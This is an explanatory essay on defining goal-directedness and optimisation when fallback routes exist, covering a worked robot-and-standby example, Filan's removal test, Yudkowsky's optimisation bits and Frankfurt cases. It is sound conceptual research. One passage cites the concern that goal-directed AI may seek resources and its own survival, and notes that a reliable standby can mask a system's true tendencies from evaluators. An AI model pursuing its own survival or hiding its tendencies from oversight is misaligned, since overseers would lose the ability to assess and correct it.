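# Goal-directedness, agency and optimisation in AI systems with fallback routes to their objectives

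## What are fallback routes, and why do they trouble definitions of goal pursuit?

A system is goal-directed when it behaves as it does because of the effect its behaviour has on some outcome. A woman walking to the shop for milk is goal-directed, and many researchers think some computer programs are too, such as a chess engine that moves its queen because the move makes a win more likely. Goal-directedness overlaps with agency and optimisation but is not the same as either, and those two also differ from each other. Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, though some philosophers add that an agent must plan, form intentions or act for reasons. Optimisation is a process that pushes some part of the world towards outcomes that rank high on a given measure. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats goal-directedness as one of five dimensions of agency, along with autonomy,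 efficacy, planning and intentionality, so one system may be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others.

A natural way to define goal-directedness precisely is to say that a system pursues a goal if the goal comes about because of the system, or would not come about without it. This definition runs into trouble when there is a fallback route, meaning that something else would bring the goal about if the system didn't. Suppose a night nurse gives a patient her medicine at ten, and a second nurse reads the chart at half past ten and would give any missed dose. The first nurse is surely trying to get the medicine into the patient, but the patient would get it even without the first nurse. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* uses the same structure, with a Go player and an unseen master behind him. It borrows this structure from Frankfurt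 cases, thought experiments in which a person acts on her own decision while an idle device would otherwise have made her do the same.

### Standbys, fallback plans and spare parts

A fallback route is any second way the objective would come about if the first way failed. Its location matters for definitions of goal pursuit.

A *standby* is a person, machine or process outside the system that would step in if needed, like the second nurse. In AI the standby is usually a human supervisor. Dung describes systems that control their surroundings while a human stays "on the loop", supervising, correcting and assisting. He rates such systems low on efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A self-driving car with a safety driver fits this description. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the driver turns the wheel and the passenger still gets home.

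A *fallback plan* belongs to the system itself and is another means it would use if something blocked the first, like the bus for a commuter whose train doesn't run. Psychologists have studied these plans in some detail. *Controlling the Resit Effect by Means of Investment Depreciation* uses Napolitano and Freund's notion of a contingent backup plan, which links future actions to specific conditions under which the first-choice plan has failed, and gives the resit exam as a simple example. Usually a person has to build such a plan beforehand and hold it in reserve, which takes effort that could have gone into the first plan, but a resit takes no advance effort from the student. An AI example is a coding agent (a language model that runs commands on a computer) that tries to install a software library, can't reach the download server, and writes the missing function itself.

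Some pairs of plans have no clear first choice or fallback. Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, discusses what the philosopher Richard Holton calls dual-plan cases, where a person may rationally adopt two competing plans for the same end. For example, someone might apply for two flats, intending to take whichever flat is offered first, so that neither application is clearly the fallback. Holton thinks such a person has only a partial intention towards each plan, while Archer thinks the ordinary notion of intention can account for the case.

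*Internal redundancy* means that a system has spare parts that take over a function when the usual part stops working. A person who loses one kidney can live on the other. When researchers switch off one component of a language model, another component that had contributed little sometimes takes over much of its job. Like a fallback plan, this redundancy is inside the system, but it can work without anything in the body or the network representing the failure and choosing a remedy.

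Whether a supervisor counts as a standby or as part of a system's own backup depends on where one draws the system's boundary, so one must specify that boundary first. An engineer judging a delivery robot will call the supervisor a standby. A warehouse manager who treats the robot and supervisor as a single delivery operation can fairly call the supervisor part of that operation's own backup.

One must also specify which goal is being pursued, because a fallback means serves the same goal as the means it replaces. Psychologists call the possibility of reaching one goal by several means *equifinality*. *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit* gives the example of being healthy, which a person can pursue through yoga, jogging, better food or enough sleep. A runner with a bad knee who takes up swimming is still pursuing health, but if she takes up chess because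 she has stopped caring about fitness, her goal has changed. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on giving up goals, reports an experiment by Aspinwall and Richter in which people high in optimism and self-mastery abandoned unsolvable anagrams sooner if another task was available. The other task was not a fallback route to solving the anagrams, which stayed unsolved.

Whether a change counts as a fallback or a switch of goal depends on how we describe the goal. If the runner wanted to be a runner, then swimming is also a switch. Goals come in layers, as when someone runs on Tuesday to stay fit and stays fit to live long, and a change of goal on one layer may be a change of means on the layer above. Saying that a system fell back on a second means therefore assumes something about which goal it had.

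### A robot and two doors

In a simple example, a robot carries a parcel to a corridor with two doors, and the recipient is equally likely to be behind either. The robot sees which door is correct and chooses it with probability 0.8. This closely follows an example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), where a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The robot example adds a standby, which corrects a wrong choice with probability r. If the robot never turns up, the standby delivers the parcel instead, also with probability r.

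The robot delivers the parcel by itself in 80% of cases. The standby rescues a fraction r of the other 20%, so the parcel arrives with probability 0.8 + 0.2r. This probability is 0.8 with no standby and 0.9 when r is 0.5. When r is 1, the parcel always arrives, with or without the robot.

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses actions from what it observes. The robot's policy is to take the right door four times in five and the wrong one otherwise. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a policy as a rule that picks an action given the history so far and the goal, and an optimal agent as a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the goal. It also allows for bounded agents, which fall short of the optimal one by no more than a stated failure rate. If the standby counts as part of the robot's surroundings, the robot's shortfall is 0.2(1 − r). When r = 1, the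 shortfall is zero, as it would be for a robot that chose doors by tossing a coin.

A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that a system is supposed to pursue. Here it can give 1 to a delivered parcel and 0 to an undelivered one. MacDermott and colleagues use +1 and −1 for their mouse, but this makes no difference because the ranking is the same and their measure doesn't change when utilities are shifted or rescaled.

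A *causal model* is a set of variables with rules saying how each depends on others. In the corridor, the variables are which door is correct, which door the robot chooses, what the standby does, and whether the parcel arrives. The parcel arrives if the robot chooses the correct door or the standby succeeds. We can use the model to work out what would follow from an *intervention*, which is a change made from outside. An intervention can set the value of one variable, as when someone pushes the robot through the left door on a single run, or change a rule, as when someone disconnects the standby for good. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions made before a system settles its policy, which it can adapt to, from those made afterwards without its awareness, which it can't. In the paper's example, a mouse could become aware of a change by meeting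 it in repeated trials.

Finally, an outcome is *counterfactually dependent* on a supposed cause if the outcome would have been different had the cause been absent. Delivery depends on the robot in this sense when r = 0, but not when r = 1. Even with the standby installed, the robot's choice still varies with the position of the right door, as it did before. A standby can therefore remove the outcome's dependence on the robot without changing the robot's dependence on facts about the outcome. Much of the disagreement over how to define goal pursuit concerns which of these two dependences should count.

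### Does the robot know about the standby?

If the robot doesn't know that the standby exists, the standby changes only what would have happened, but a robot that knows about it may behave differently from the start.

People can put less effort into a goal when they have a fallback. In the laboratory study reported in *Do Resit Exams Promote Lower Investments of Study Time?*, the prospect of a resit led participants to invest less study time in a fictional exam. The study calls this rational, since the participants were trying to reach their goal with the least effort. In Scientific American's *Having a "Plan B" Can Hurt Your Chances of Success*, researchers who ran related experiments say a similar effect arose because people who had thought through a backup plan wanted the reward less. From the drop in effort alone, an observer can't tell whether someone wants the goal as much as before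 and is saving effort, or wants it less.

The robot is in the student's position if looking to see which door is right drains its battery. Suppose the drain is as bad as losing 0.1 of a delivery, and that a robot which doesn't look picks a door at random. The parcel arrives with probability 0.5 + 0.5r if the robot doesn't look and 0.8 + 0.2r if it does, so looking adds 0.3(1 − r). With no standby this gain is 0.3, which easily justifies the battery drain, but with r at 0.9 it is only 0.03. A robot that knows r and weighs the gain against the drain should stop looking once r passes two thirds. From then on its choices don't depend on where the recipient is, so to an observer it looks like a robot with no interest in parcels.

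A system's knowledge also affects what we can say it intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes intention depend on the agent's subjective causal model, meaning how the agent believes the world works. In one of its examples, Louis intends to kill his uncle but doesn't realise that a certain pedestrian is his uncle, so on this account he doesn't intend to kill the pedestrian. Similarly, in the corridor example, a robot unaware of the standby has a model in which delivery depends on its own choice, even at r = 1, when it actually doesn't.

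Later sections vary both r and what the robot knows, and some of them give the robot a second means of its own.

### What a definition is for

Whether this matters depends on what we use the word "goal" for. One use is to recognise a goal before it causes harm. Kenton and colleagues worry that a competent goal-directed system may go wrong in conditions its designers didn't anticipate, or may seek resources and its own survival because these help with almost any goal. A standby can hide large differences between systems. At r = 1, a robot that heads for the right door four times in five delivers every parcel, but so do a robot that tosses a coin and one that heads for the wrong door four times in five. When the standby breaks down, they deliver 80, 50 and 20 per cent of their parcels respectively.

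Definitions of goal pursuit are also used to assign responsibility. When a system has done damage, people want to know whether it was aiming for that result or caused it as a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* offers a definition of intention that separates desired effects from accidental side effects. If a second system would have done the same damage a minute later, the question of intention remains, but "it would have happened anyway" now sounds like a defence. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is one.

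A definition also helps an evaluator with limited time choose between removing the system, blocking one of its means, changing the effects of its actions, and inspecting its internals. She needs a way to rule out accidents, too. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as anything designed for the purpose, but they don't count it as an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. MacDermott and colleagues hope that a measure of goal-directedness would help companies and researchers track how goal-directed their systems are, but they admit that someone could use it to build more dangerous ones.

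How, then, should one judge a proposed definition? Shimi, Campolo and Collman, in a 2021 review that looked at philosophy and neuroscience as well as AI safety, collected the intuitions that writers on goal-directedness kept returning to and turned them into tests:

- Goals can't include every possible utility function. For any behaviour whatever, one can write a function that gives 1 to exactly what happened and 0 to everything else, and then even a twitch maximises something.
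- The definition should supply a way of explaining systems by their goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the better this explanation should predict its behaviour compared with a purely mechanical one.
- Goal-directedness should bring generalisation, in the sense that the system adapts its behaviour when its environment changes.
- More goal-directed systems should have goals on longer timescales. This intuition turned up almost entirely in writing on AI safety; elsewhere a system that looks only at immediate consequences can still have goals.
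- The ability to reach the goal matters only up to a low minimum, since a bad chess player is trying to win too. Efficiency in pursuing it should rise with goal-directedness.

The three presented these as intuitions drawn from the literature and did not claim that each must hold. One critic would have preferred to start from the standard arguments about AI risk, look for a definition that makes them work, and count it against the arguments if there were none. Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to prove that no such definition exists. Researchers were still working on the question in 2025, when *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* appeared.

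None of the five tests requires that the goal would be missed without the system, but fallback routes still complicate their use, especially for the tests of generalisation and efficiency. Suppose a builder swaps the two rooms overnight and the robot, working from an old map, goes to the wrong door every time. A reliable standby keeps the parcels arriving, so the system appears from the delivery record to cope well with the change, even though the robot has not adapted. A robot that did adapt, by passing the parcel through a window when it found its door jammed, would leave the same record. An evaluator has to look at how the parcels were delivered to tell the two cases apart.

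## Is a system optimising only if the goal would be missed without it?

An evaluator could check whether the robot contributes to delivery by taking it away for a week and counting the parcels delivered. The *removal test* is a definition of optimisation based on this idea. As AI safety researcher Daniel Filan states it in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a system is optimising for a goal if and only if the goal has a higher value than it would if the system didn't exist or were a random jumble of its own parts.

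Filan first described this test in 2018 in order to argue against it, and named proposals by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld as examples. He wanted a better definition because a neural network trained to earn high reward may end up searching for actions that score well on some other measure, one that happened to match the reward so far. He wanted to be able to detect such a search by examining the program, ideally before anyone ran it.

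### Yudkowsky's bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, offers a number where the removal test gives only a yes or no. Suppose we know which outcomes a system prefers. We list everything that could have happened, count the outcomes at least as good as the actual one, and divide by the total. The smaller this share, the smaller the target the system has hit. Taking a logarithm turns the share into bits:

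optimisation power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later attempt to improve on this measure, gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the power is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share, so a one-in-a-million result has a power of 19.9 bits.

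Outcomes are rarely all equally likely, so each needs a probability. Yudkowsky uses the probabilities that would hold without optimisation, so his bits express how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimisation process was at work. Like the removal test, the measure compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The situation used for comparison is the *baseline*.

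Yudkowsky also says that a system is optimising only if we can't describe it better without mentioning optimisation. A coin that always lands heads isn't optimising for heads, because "it always lands heads" is enough to predict everything it does.

Filan probably meant the proposal in Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), a paper on ethics. Preference utilitarians think we should satisfy preferences, so they need a way to tell which preferences a physical thing has. Oesterheld models the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. An agent is a pattern of cells, and he uses Bayes' theorem to infer from the pattern which utility functions the agent probably has. It is clearer what removing a system would involve in a grid, where one can overwrite its cells, than in a corridor or a human body.

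### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018, Filan gave examples of things that pass the removal test without optimising for the goal in question. One, which came from Abram Demski, is the lid of a water bottle. Without the lid, or with a hole in it, the water would evaporate or spill. The lid therefore passes the test for keeping water in the bottle, but it is only a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay there.

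Filan admitted that this example wasn't very compelling, because Yudkowsky's extra condition excludes the lid. "A rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimiser of water retention". But he was uneasy about relying on that condition. Some programs fall short of the best result in complicated ways that anyone with the source code can easily predict, and he thought these programs should surely still count as optimisers.

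Filan's other example was his own liver, which is complex and hard to describe, so the condition doesn't exclude it. Without a liver he couldn't live or earn, and his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine his liver doing anything that would make him much richer. By the removal test, his liver is close to a perfect optimiser of his bank balance. Filan thinks it is more accurate to describe the liver as breaking down toxins, making proteins and producing chemicals for digestion.

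Several commenters tried to repair the test. One kept the comparison with what would happen without the thing, but took passing to show only that the thing is *downstream from an optimiser*, meaning that it was produced by something that optimised for the goal. This works well for the lid, which has a designer. Filan agreed that origins were important, but objected that the earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer of them without it. His liver would be downstream from an optimiser of his income, which also seemed wrong to him. The commenter accepted that the optimiser must also have helped cause the thing to exist. The crust then fails the test, since nobody who wanted hotels made it. But an evaluator now needs another test to find the optimiser behind the thing.

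Another suggestion was to look at what lies between the system and the supposed goal. The liver affects the bank balance only by affecting health, so perhaps it optimises for health. But it affects health only through particular chemicals, and the same reasoning would eventually lead us to say that the liver maximises exactly the physical effects it has. The proposal therefore needs a penalty for complicated descriptions, and what counts as complicated depends on the observer. "Health" may be the simplest adequate description for most people, while a doctor would find "removes toxins" almost as simple and more accurate.

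Another commenter proposed that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of behaving that affect it, and have a link from sensing to acting that tends to raise some measure. A lid doesn't qualify, because it senses nothing and has only one way to behave. A liver senses the state of the blood but not of a bank account, so it doesn't count as optimising the bank balance. This definition handles both of Filan's examples well, but it does so by abandoning the removal test, because it doesn't compare the world with and without the system.

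One can also accept some of the odd results. *Defining optimization* accepts that optimisers include simple physical systems that settle towards a particular state, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. It says that agents are the more interesting kind of optimiser.

### The Go player

Filan later realised that he could also challenge the test with an optimiser that fails it. In his example, modelled on a Frankfurt case, he is playing Go. He imagines the consequences of various moves and plays the ones that make him more likely to win, and he is fairly good at it. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan starts playing very bad moves, dies or vanishes, Shin will take over and play better than Filan did.

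Filan's side is therefore more likely to win if he disappears. This is a worse problem for the removal test than a case in which his presence makes no difference, because the test counts him as optimising for defeat even though he chooses every move in order to win. Filan thinks other definitions work better, including the one in *The ground of optimization*, which requires a tendency to reach a small set of target states despite disturbances.

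### The robot and its standby

The same thing happens in the corridor example, where it is easy to quantify. The numbers below are calculated from this invented example and don't come from published work.

With a correcting standby, the robot's presence raises the chance of delivery from r to 0.8 + 0.2r, a gain of 0.8(1 − r). The gain is 0.8 with no standby, 0.08 when r is 0.9, and zero when r is 1. The robot's score therefore falls as the standby becomes more reliable, even though the robot's behaviour stays the same.

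Now suppose the standby never corrects the robot and acts only when the robot is missing. The parcel arrives with probability 0.8 if the robot is there and r if it isn't. The difference, 0.8 − r, is negative whenever r exceeds 0.8. If r is 0.95, the difference is −0.15, as if the robot were working against delivery, although the standby is just more reliable.

Filan's wording allows for either removing the system or scrambling it, and in his Go example both bring Shin to the board. In the corridor example, the two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a scrambled robot still rolls down the corridor but picks its door at random. The standby sees a robot and stays idle, so the parcel arrives with probability 0.5. With the real robot the probability is 0.8, which is higher than with the scrambled robot but lower than the 0.95 with no robot.

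We can also measure a delivery in Yudkowsky's bits, using the randomly choosing robot as the baseline. With a correcting standby, that robot delivers with probability 0.5 + 0.5r. A delivery therefore measures 1 bit without a standby and about 0.07 bits when r is 0.9.

| What is compared | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting standby: robot against no robot | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
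| Correcting standby: robot against random robot | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Correcting standby: bits per delivery, random robot as baseline | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Standby only when robot is missing: robot against no robot | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Standby only when robot is missing: robot against random robot | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Comparing a system with its absence can also be too lenient a test. Suppose a robot heads for the wrong door four times in five and has no standby. It still delivers a fifth of the parcels, and none would be delivered without it, so it passes the removal test for delivery. It fails only when compared with the random robot, which delivers half.

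Yudkowsky hoped that bits would serve as evidence, so that a highly optimised result would strongly suggest an optimiser. A commenter on his post pointed out that the inference also depends on how likely the result would be if there were an optimiser. If we knew that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against there being one, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. In the corridor with no standby, a delivery is 1.6 times as likely from the real robot as from the random one (0.8 against 0.5). With a correcting standby at r = 0.9, it is only 1.03 times as likely (0.98 against 0.95). An evaluator who sees only deliveries would need very many of them to tell the robots apart.

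### Should the player have let the master play?

A commenter on Filan's Go example doubted that it works. The commenter argued that if Filan wants his side to win, he pursues that goal badly unless he lets Shin play. If he instead wants to win by himself or have fun, he may be pursuing that goal very well, and it is no surprise that he does badly at a goal he doesn't have. The commenter recognised that this reasoning could make everyone count as perfectly optimising for whatever they happen to do, and would therefore allow only goals with a simple description.

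This is a good reply when the player knows about the master. A player who knows that Shin is waiting and cares only about his side's result should get up from the board. If the robot knows that a standby with r = 0.95 will step in whenever it stays away, and its only goal is delivery, it should stay in its cupboard. If it goes to the corridor anyway, it has either made a mistake or has another goal, such as delivering the parcel itself. The −0.15 is then a fair measure of how much worse its choice is for delivery.

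But Filan's player doesn't know that Shin is there. As far as he can tell, leaving the board would lose the game, so he stays and plays the best moves he can find. Someone who wanted only to win would do the same. His ignorance of Shin may limit how well he pursues the goal, but it is no reason to think he has a different goal.

The commenter conceded that mistaken agents are a problem for this approach and gave another example. Alice has spent her life in a room with a single button. People outside have given her every possible proof that pressing it creates nice paintings, but it actually destroys them. Alice likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. If we judge her goal by the actual effects, she wants to destroy paintings. The removal test gives the same wrong answer, since more paintings would survive without her. Her false belief is enough to reverse the result, even though there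 is no standby.

The natural remedy is to make the comparison using the agent's own beliefs. A robot that has never heard of the standby expects 0.8 fewer deliveries if it is absent, whatever r is, so it passes. A robot that knows about the better understudy expects to do harm by turning up, so it fails, which is what the reply to Filan recommends. However, the evaluator must now find out what the robot believes, and the commenter was unhappy with both ways they saw of doing this. We could judge every agent by one fixed set of prior beliefs, but agents with different priors would then look silly to us. Or we could try to extract each agent's own beliefs, which requires working out what concepts it uses to represent the world. The commenter calls this problem ontology identification and considers it the core difficulty.

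The revised test would have a gap even if the extraction succeeded. Suppose the player knows that Shin will silently correct any bad move, so a win is certain, but he keeps looking for good moves anyway. He believes he makes no difference to the result, so the revised test gives him zero. The reply doesn't help either, because he loses nothing by continuing to play and there is no shortcoming to explain. Comparing the result with and without him won't show whether he is playing to win or just passing the time.

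### Would another baseline rescue the test?

Filan removes only the system being examined. Yudkowsky's wording suggests removing more, because his baseline is a world with no optimisation processes. In the Go case, this means removing Shin as well as Filan. Random moves would then almost never beat a competent opponent, so a win counts as many bits of optimisation, and Shin's presence no longer counts against Filan.

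This baseline gives a more sensible answer about the game, but it scores the win regardless of who produced it. If Shin had taken over and won, the win would have scored just as many bits. In the corridor, removing both the standby and the robot's ability to see where the recipient is leaves a random robot that delivers half the time, so every delivery scores 1 bit. With a perfect correcting standby, even the robot that prefers the wrong door scores that bit every time. An evaluator can tell that something in the corridor is optimising for delivery, but not whether it is the robot. She also has to decide that the standby is an optimiser before she can remove it, which is awkward if she is supposed to use the baseline to work out what an optimiser is.

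*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the world without optimisers with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. For the robot, this brings back the earlier choice, because the mathematics doesn't determine which default to use. The robot scores −0.15 if the default is not to act, since the better understudy then steps in, and 0.3 if the default is to pick a door at random. *How to measure optimisation power* raises a similar objection to the one-in-a-million example, that it is unclear what exactly a million random tries would be.

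*Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the power of an action as the average number of bits over the outcomes it may lead to. With no standby, a delivery scores 1 bit and a failure scores 0, so the robot averages 0.8 bits. But the coin-tossing robot averages 0.5 bits when measured against itself, and the robot that prefers the wrong door averages 0.2. A positive score therefore doesn't show that a system does better than the default unless the default's own score has been subtracted first.

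The same work also tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another, since Yudkowsky's bits use only the order of outcomes. One version measures what share of the default expected utility, counted upwards from the worst possible outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. Adding a dreadful outcome with zero probability ruins this measure. Nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding that outcome, which would have been avoided anyway, so the agent gets almost no credit for anything it does. The researchers did not find a measure that satisfied them.

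One commenter argued that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a fair measure should give more credit for the desert taco. But building that into the baseline requires already knowing how hard the task is in each place, which is close to what the measure was supposed to quantify. The commenter also imagined two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, although both are equally easy to press.

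Others worried that a measure based on surprise depends too much on the observer, because someone who knew everything would never be surprised and so would find no optimisers. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that surprise is measured relative to the hypothesis that there is no optimiser, which the observer need not believe. The defender also took the bits to measure how much optimisation is happening without defining optimisation, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. This seems the fairest reading of Yudkowsky's proposal, but it means the definition of optimisation has to come from somewhere else.

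One comparison does give a sensible result for the robot. If an engineer disconnects the standby and compares the robot with one that picks doors at random, the robot delivers 80% of the parcels and the random one delivers 50%. But she can choose this comparison only because she already suspects that what matters is whether the robot's choice of door follows the recipient's position. She is also no longer testing whether parcels would go missing without the robot in the actual corridor, where the standby is connected.

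### Marginal contribution

The removal test measures *marginal contribution*, which is how much better or worse an outcome is with the system present, given everything else that is there. This is often useful. For example, a warehouse manager deciding whether to pay for the robot should care that it adds only 0.08 of a delivery when r is 0.9. But a large marginal contribution does not show that a system is optimising for the outcome. Filan's liver makes a large marginal contribution to his bank balance, and it would be a mistake to infer that the liver is optimising for his wealth.

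Marginal contributions also don't divide the credit for a result. With a perfect correcting standby, the robot and the standby together deliver every parcel, and without either of them nothing arrives. Removing only the robot leaves the delivery rate at 1, while removing only the standby lowers it to 0.8. Their marginal contributions are therefore 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.2, although together they raise the delivery rate from 0 to 1.

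The manager who treats the robot and standby as one operation avoids this difficulty, since removing the operation removes both. The removal test also works when the robot has its own fallback plan, for the same reason. If the robot can pass a parcel through a window when a door jams, removing the robot also removes the window route. The difficulty returns if the evaluator only jams the door, because the parcel still arrives and she might wrongly conclude that going to the door had nothing to do with delivery.

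Marginal contribution can also change while the system stays the same. If the perfect standby breaks down, the robot's contribution jumps from 0 to 0.8 of a delivery. The same applies to a robot trying to do damage that another machine would otherwise do. Switching the robot off today would prevent nothing, but an evaluator who concluded that it was harmless would be wrong, because it could still cause the damage if the other machine failed.

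## Can an agent act and be responsible when the outcome was assured anyway?

People who have done harm sometimes say in their defence that it would have happened anyway, or that they had no choice. This defence relies on what the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called the *principle of alternate possibilities*. Under this principle, a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch. We would normally blame Kurt, but not if a bully or a neurological disorder had forced him to do it. It is natural to think that we excuse him in these cases because he had to take the lunch.

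The principle matters a great deal in the debate over free will. *Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true and implies that nobody can ever act differently, then by the principle nobody is responsible for anything. *Compatibilists* think people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Until the 1960s, both they and their opponents usually took the principle for granted.

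The removal test resembles this principle because, under both, an unused backup affects what we say about the agent who did the work. An argument against the principle may therefore also show what is wrong with the test.

### Jones and Black

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. He noticed that in the examples people use to support it, the same circumstance both removes a person's alternatives and makes her act. The bully's threat, for example, both leaves Kurt no option and makes him act. Frankfurt looked for a case in which something removes a person's alternatives without making her act.

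Frankfurt began with a man called Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones's responsibility depends on how the threat affects him. If he is so stubborn that he always does what he has decided, the threat changes nothing and he is fully responsible. If the threat terrifies him into forgetting his decision and acting from fear alone, he isn't responsible for the action, although he may be for the earlier decision. Frankfurt was most interested in a Jones who takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but who acts on the decision he had already made. He thought we should judge this Jones as if nobody had threatened him.

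Jones could arguably still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather stay hidden. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to choose something else, he will make Jones decide and act as Black wants. Readers may pick any method they think would leave Jones no alternative, such as hypnosis or direct manipulation of his nerves. In the end, Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

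Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though Jones couldn't have done otherwise. Without Black, Jones would have performed the same action for the same reasons. Black's presence doesn't help to explain what Jones did, so Frankfurt sees no reason to give it any weight in judging him. A machine or a natural process could also play Black's part.

Frankfurt proposed a different principle, that someone isn't responsible for an action if she did it only because she couldn't have done anything else. He included "only" because the lack of an alternative may be just part of why a person acts, and she may also really want to do it. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, illustrates the difference with two drug addicts who don't mind being addicted. The first takes the drug solely because he believes he can't resist, while the second takes it because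 he wants it and may not know that he couldn't resist. Fischer thinks Frankfurt should hold only the second addict responsible.

### Flickers of freedom

Many replies to Frankfurt try to find an alternative that he overlooked. In Fischer's version of the story, Black is a neurosurgeon whose implant will make Jones vote for Reagan if Jones shows any inclination to vote for Carter. Jones votes for Reagan without the implant doing anything. He couldn't have avoided voting for Reagan, but he could have avoided doing so *on his own*, by leaning towards Carter and triggering the implant. Fischer later called such small alternatives "flickers of freedom", and some defenders of the principle think a flicker is enough for responsibility.

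Peter van Inwagen developed a version of this reply in 1978. It depends on how we count events. If events with different causes are different events, the vote the implant would have produced isn't the vote Jones cast, so Jones could have prevented the actual vote. He couldn't have prevented the general fact that he votes for Reagan one way or another, but van Inwagen denies that Jones is responsible for that fact.

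Fischer doubts this way of counting events. If the Emperor of Japan had ordered the attack on Pearl Harbor in slightly different words, it would be odd to call it a different attack. Fischer also objects that the alternative doesn't give Jones control over his vote, because that would require him to be able to vote differently as a result of his own reasoning. In this alternative, he starts to lean towards Carter and the implant overrides him, so the different outcome isn't something he chose, and it isn't clear that he acts at all.

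Some defenders accept this but still think the flicker matters, because it indicates that nothing had determined Jones to act as he did. Others say that if Jones did not vote of his own accord, he would be refraining from something, which is a way of doing otherwise. But it is hard to see why Jones should be responsible for an ordinary vote merely because he could have been controlled instead. We hold him responsible because of how he actually reached his decision.

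Another reply appeals to general abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tim, who is stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car. Tim can drive in the sense that he has the skill, but he can't drive in his current situation. Jones likewise keeps his general ability to vote for Carter while the implant is idle, and perhaps responsibility requires only this. Critics answer that Frankfurt was attacking a more demanding principle, according to which responsibility requires an alternative in the person's actual circumstances.

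### The dilemma defence

David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet developed an objection, known as the dilemma defence, based on how Black knows when to act. Black seems to need some sign of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt had suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before he chose one option and never before he chose the other. The objectors argue that Frankfurt's example fails whether or not the sign determines the decision.

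If the sign determines the decision, an earlier cause has already settled what Jones will do. Philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible, so the example can't persuade them. If the sign is only a rough guide, Jones can still choose differently after giving the sign that keeps Black idle, so he has a real alternative.

Frankfurt's defenders have replied to both parts of the dilemma. Fischer grants, for the sake of argument, that a determined Jones may not be responsible. But he argues that this can't be because of Black, who rules out the alternatives without influencing Jones, so it would be a mistake to excuse Jones simply because he has no alternatives.

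Derk Pereboom describes a case in which no prior sign determines the decision. Joe is considering claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might go ahead. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device in Joe that would make him evade the tax if it detected such a reason, but none occurs and Joe decides on his own to evade the tax. To decide otherwise, he would first have had to think of such a reason, which would have triggered the device.

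Other versions have no sign. David Hunt imagines that something has blocked every neural pathway to a different decision, but the blocks never affect Jones's deliberation. Opponents reply that a case with only one open path is hard to distinguish from determinism.

More recent critics have turned from responsibility to action itself. Helen Steward and Maria Alvarez argue that behaviour counts as an action only if the agent had the power to avoid it. If they are right, nobody can perform an unavoidable action, so Frankfurt's story is impossible. Shabo defends Frankfurt against this view in *Agency without Avoidability*. An addict who takes a drug from an irresistible urge still seems to be doing something, which is a difficulty for Steward and Alvarez. Compatibilists also disagree among themselves. Vihvelin (2000), a compatibilist, argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate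 Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories persuade people only through a bad argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus on the principle.

The dilemma defence depends on whether someone can be responsible for a determined choice, and we can define agency and optimisation without settling that. A chess engine's move may follow strictly from its code and the position on the board, but we can still ask whether it moved the queen because this made a win more likely. Likewise, if the standby in the corridor watches which way the robot's wheels turn, and that direction determines which door the robot takes, the robot may still be going left because the recipient is on the left.

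### Guidance control

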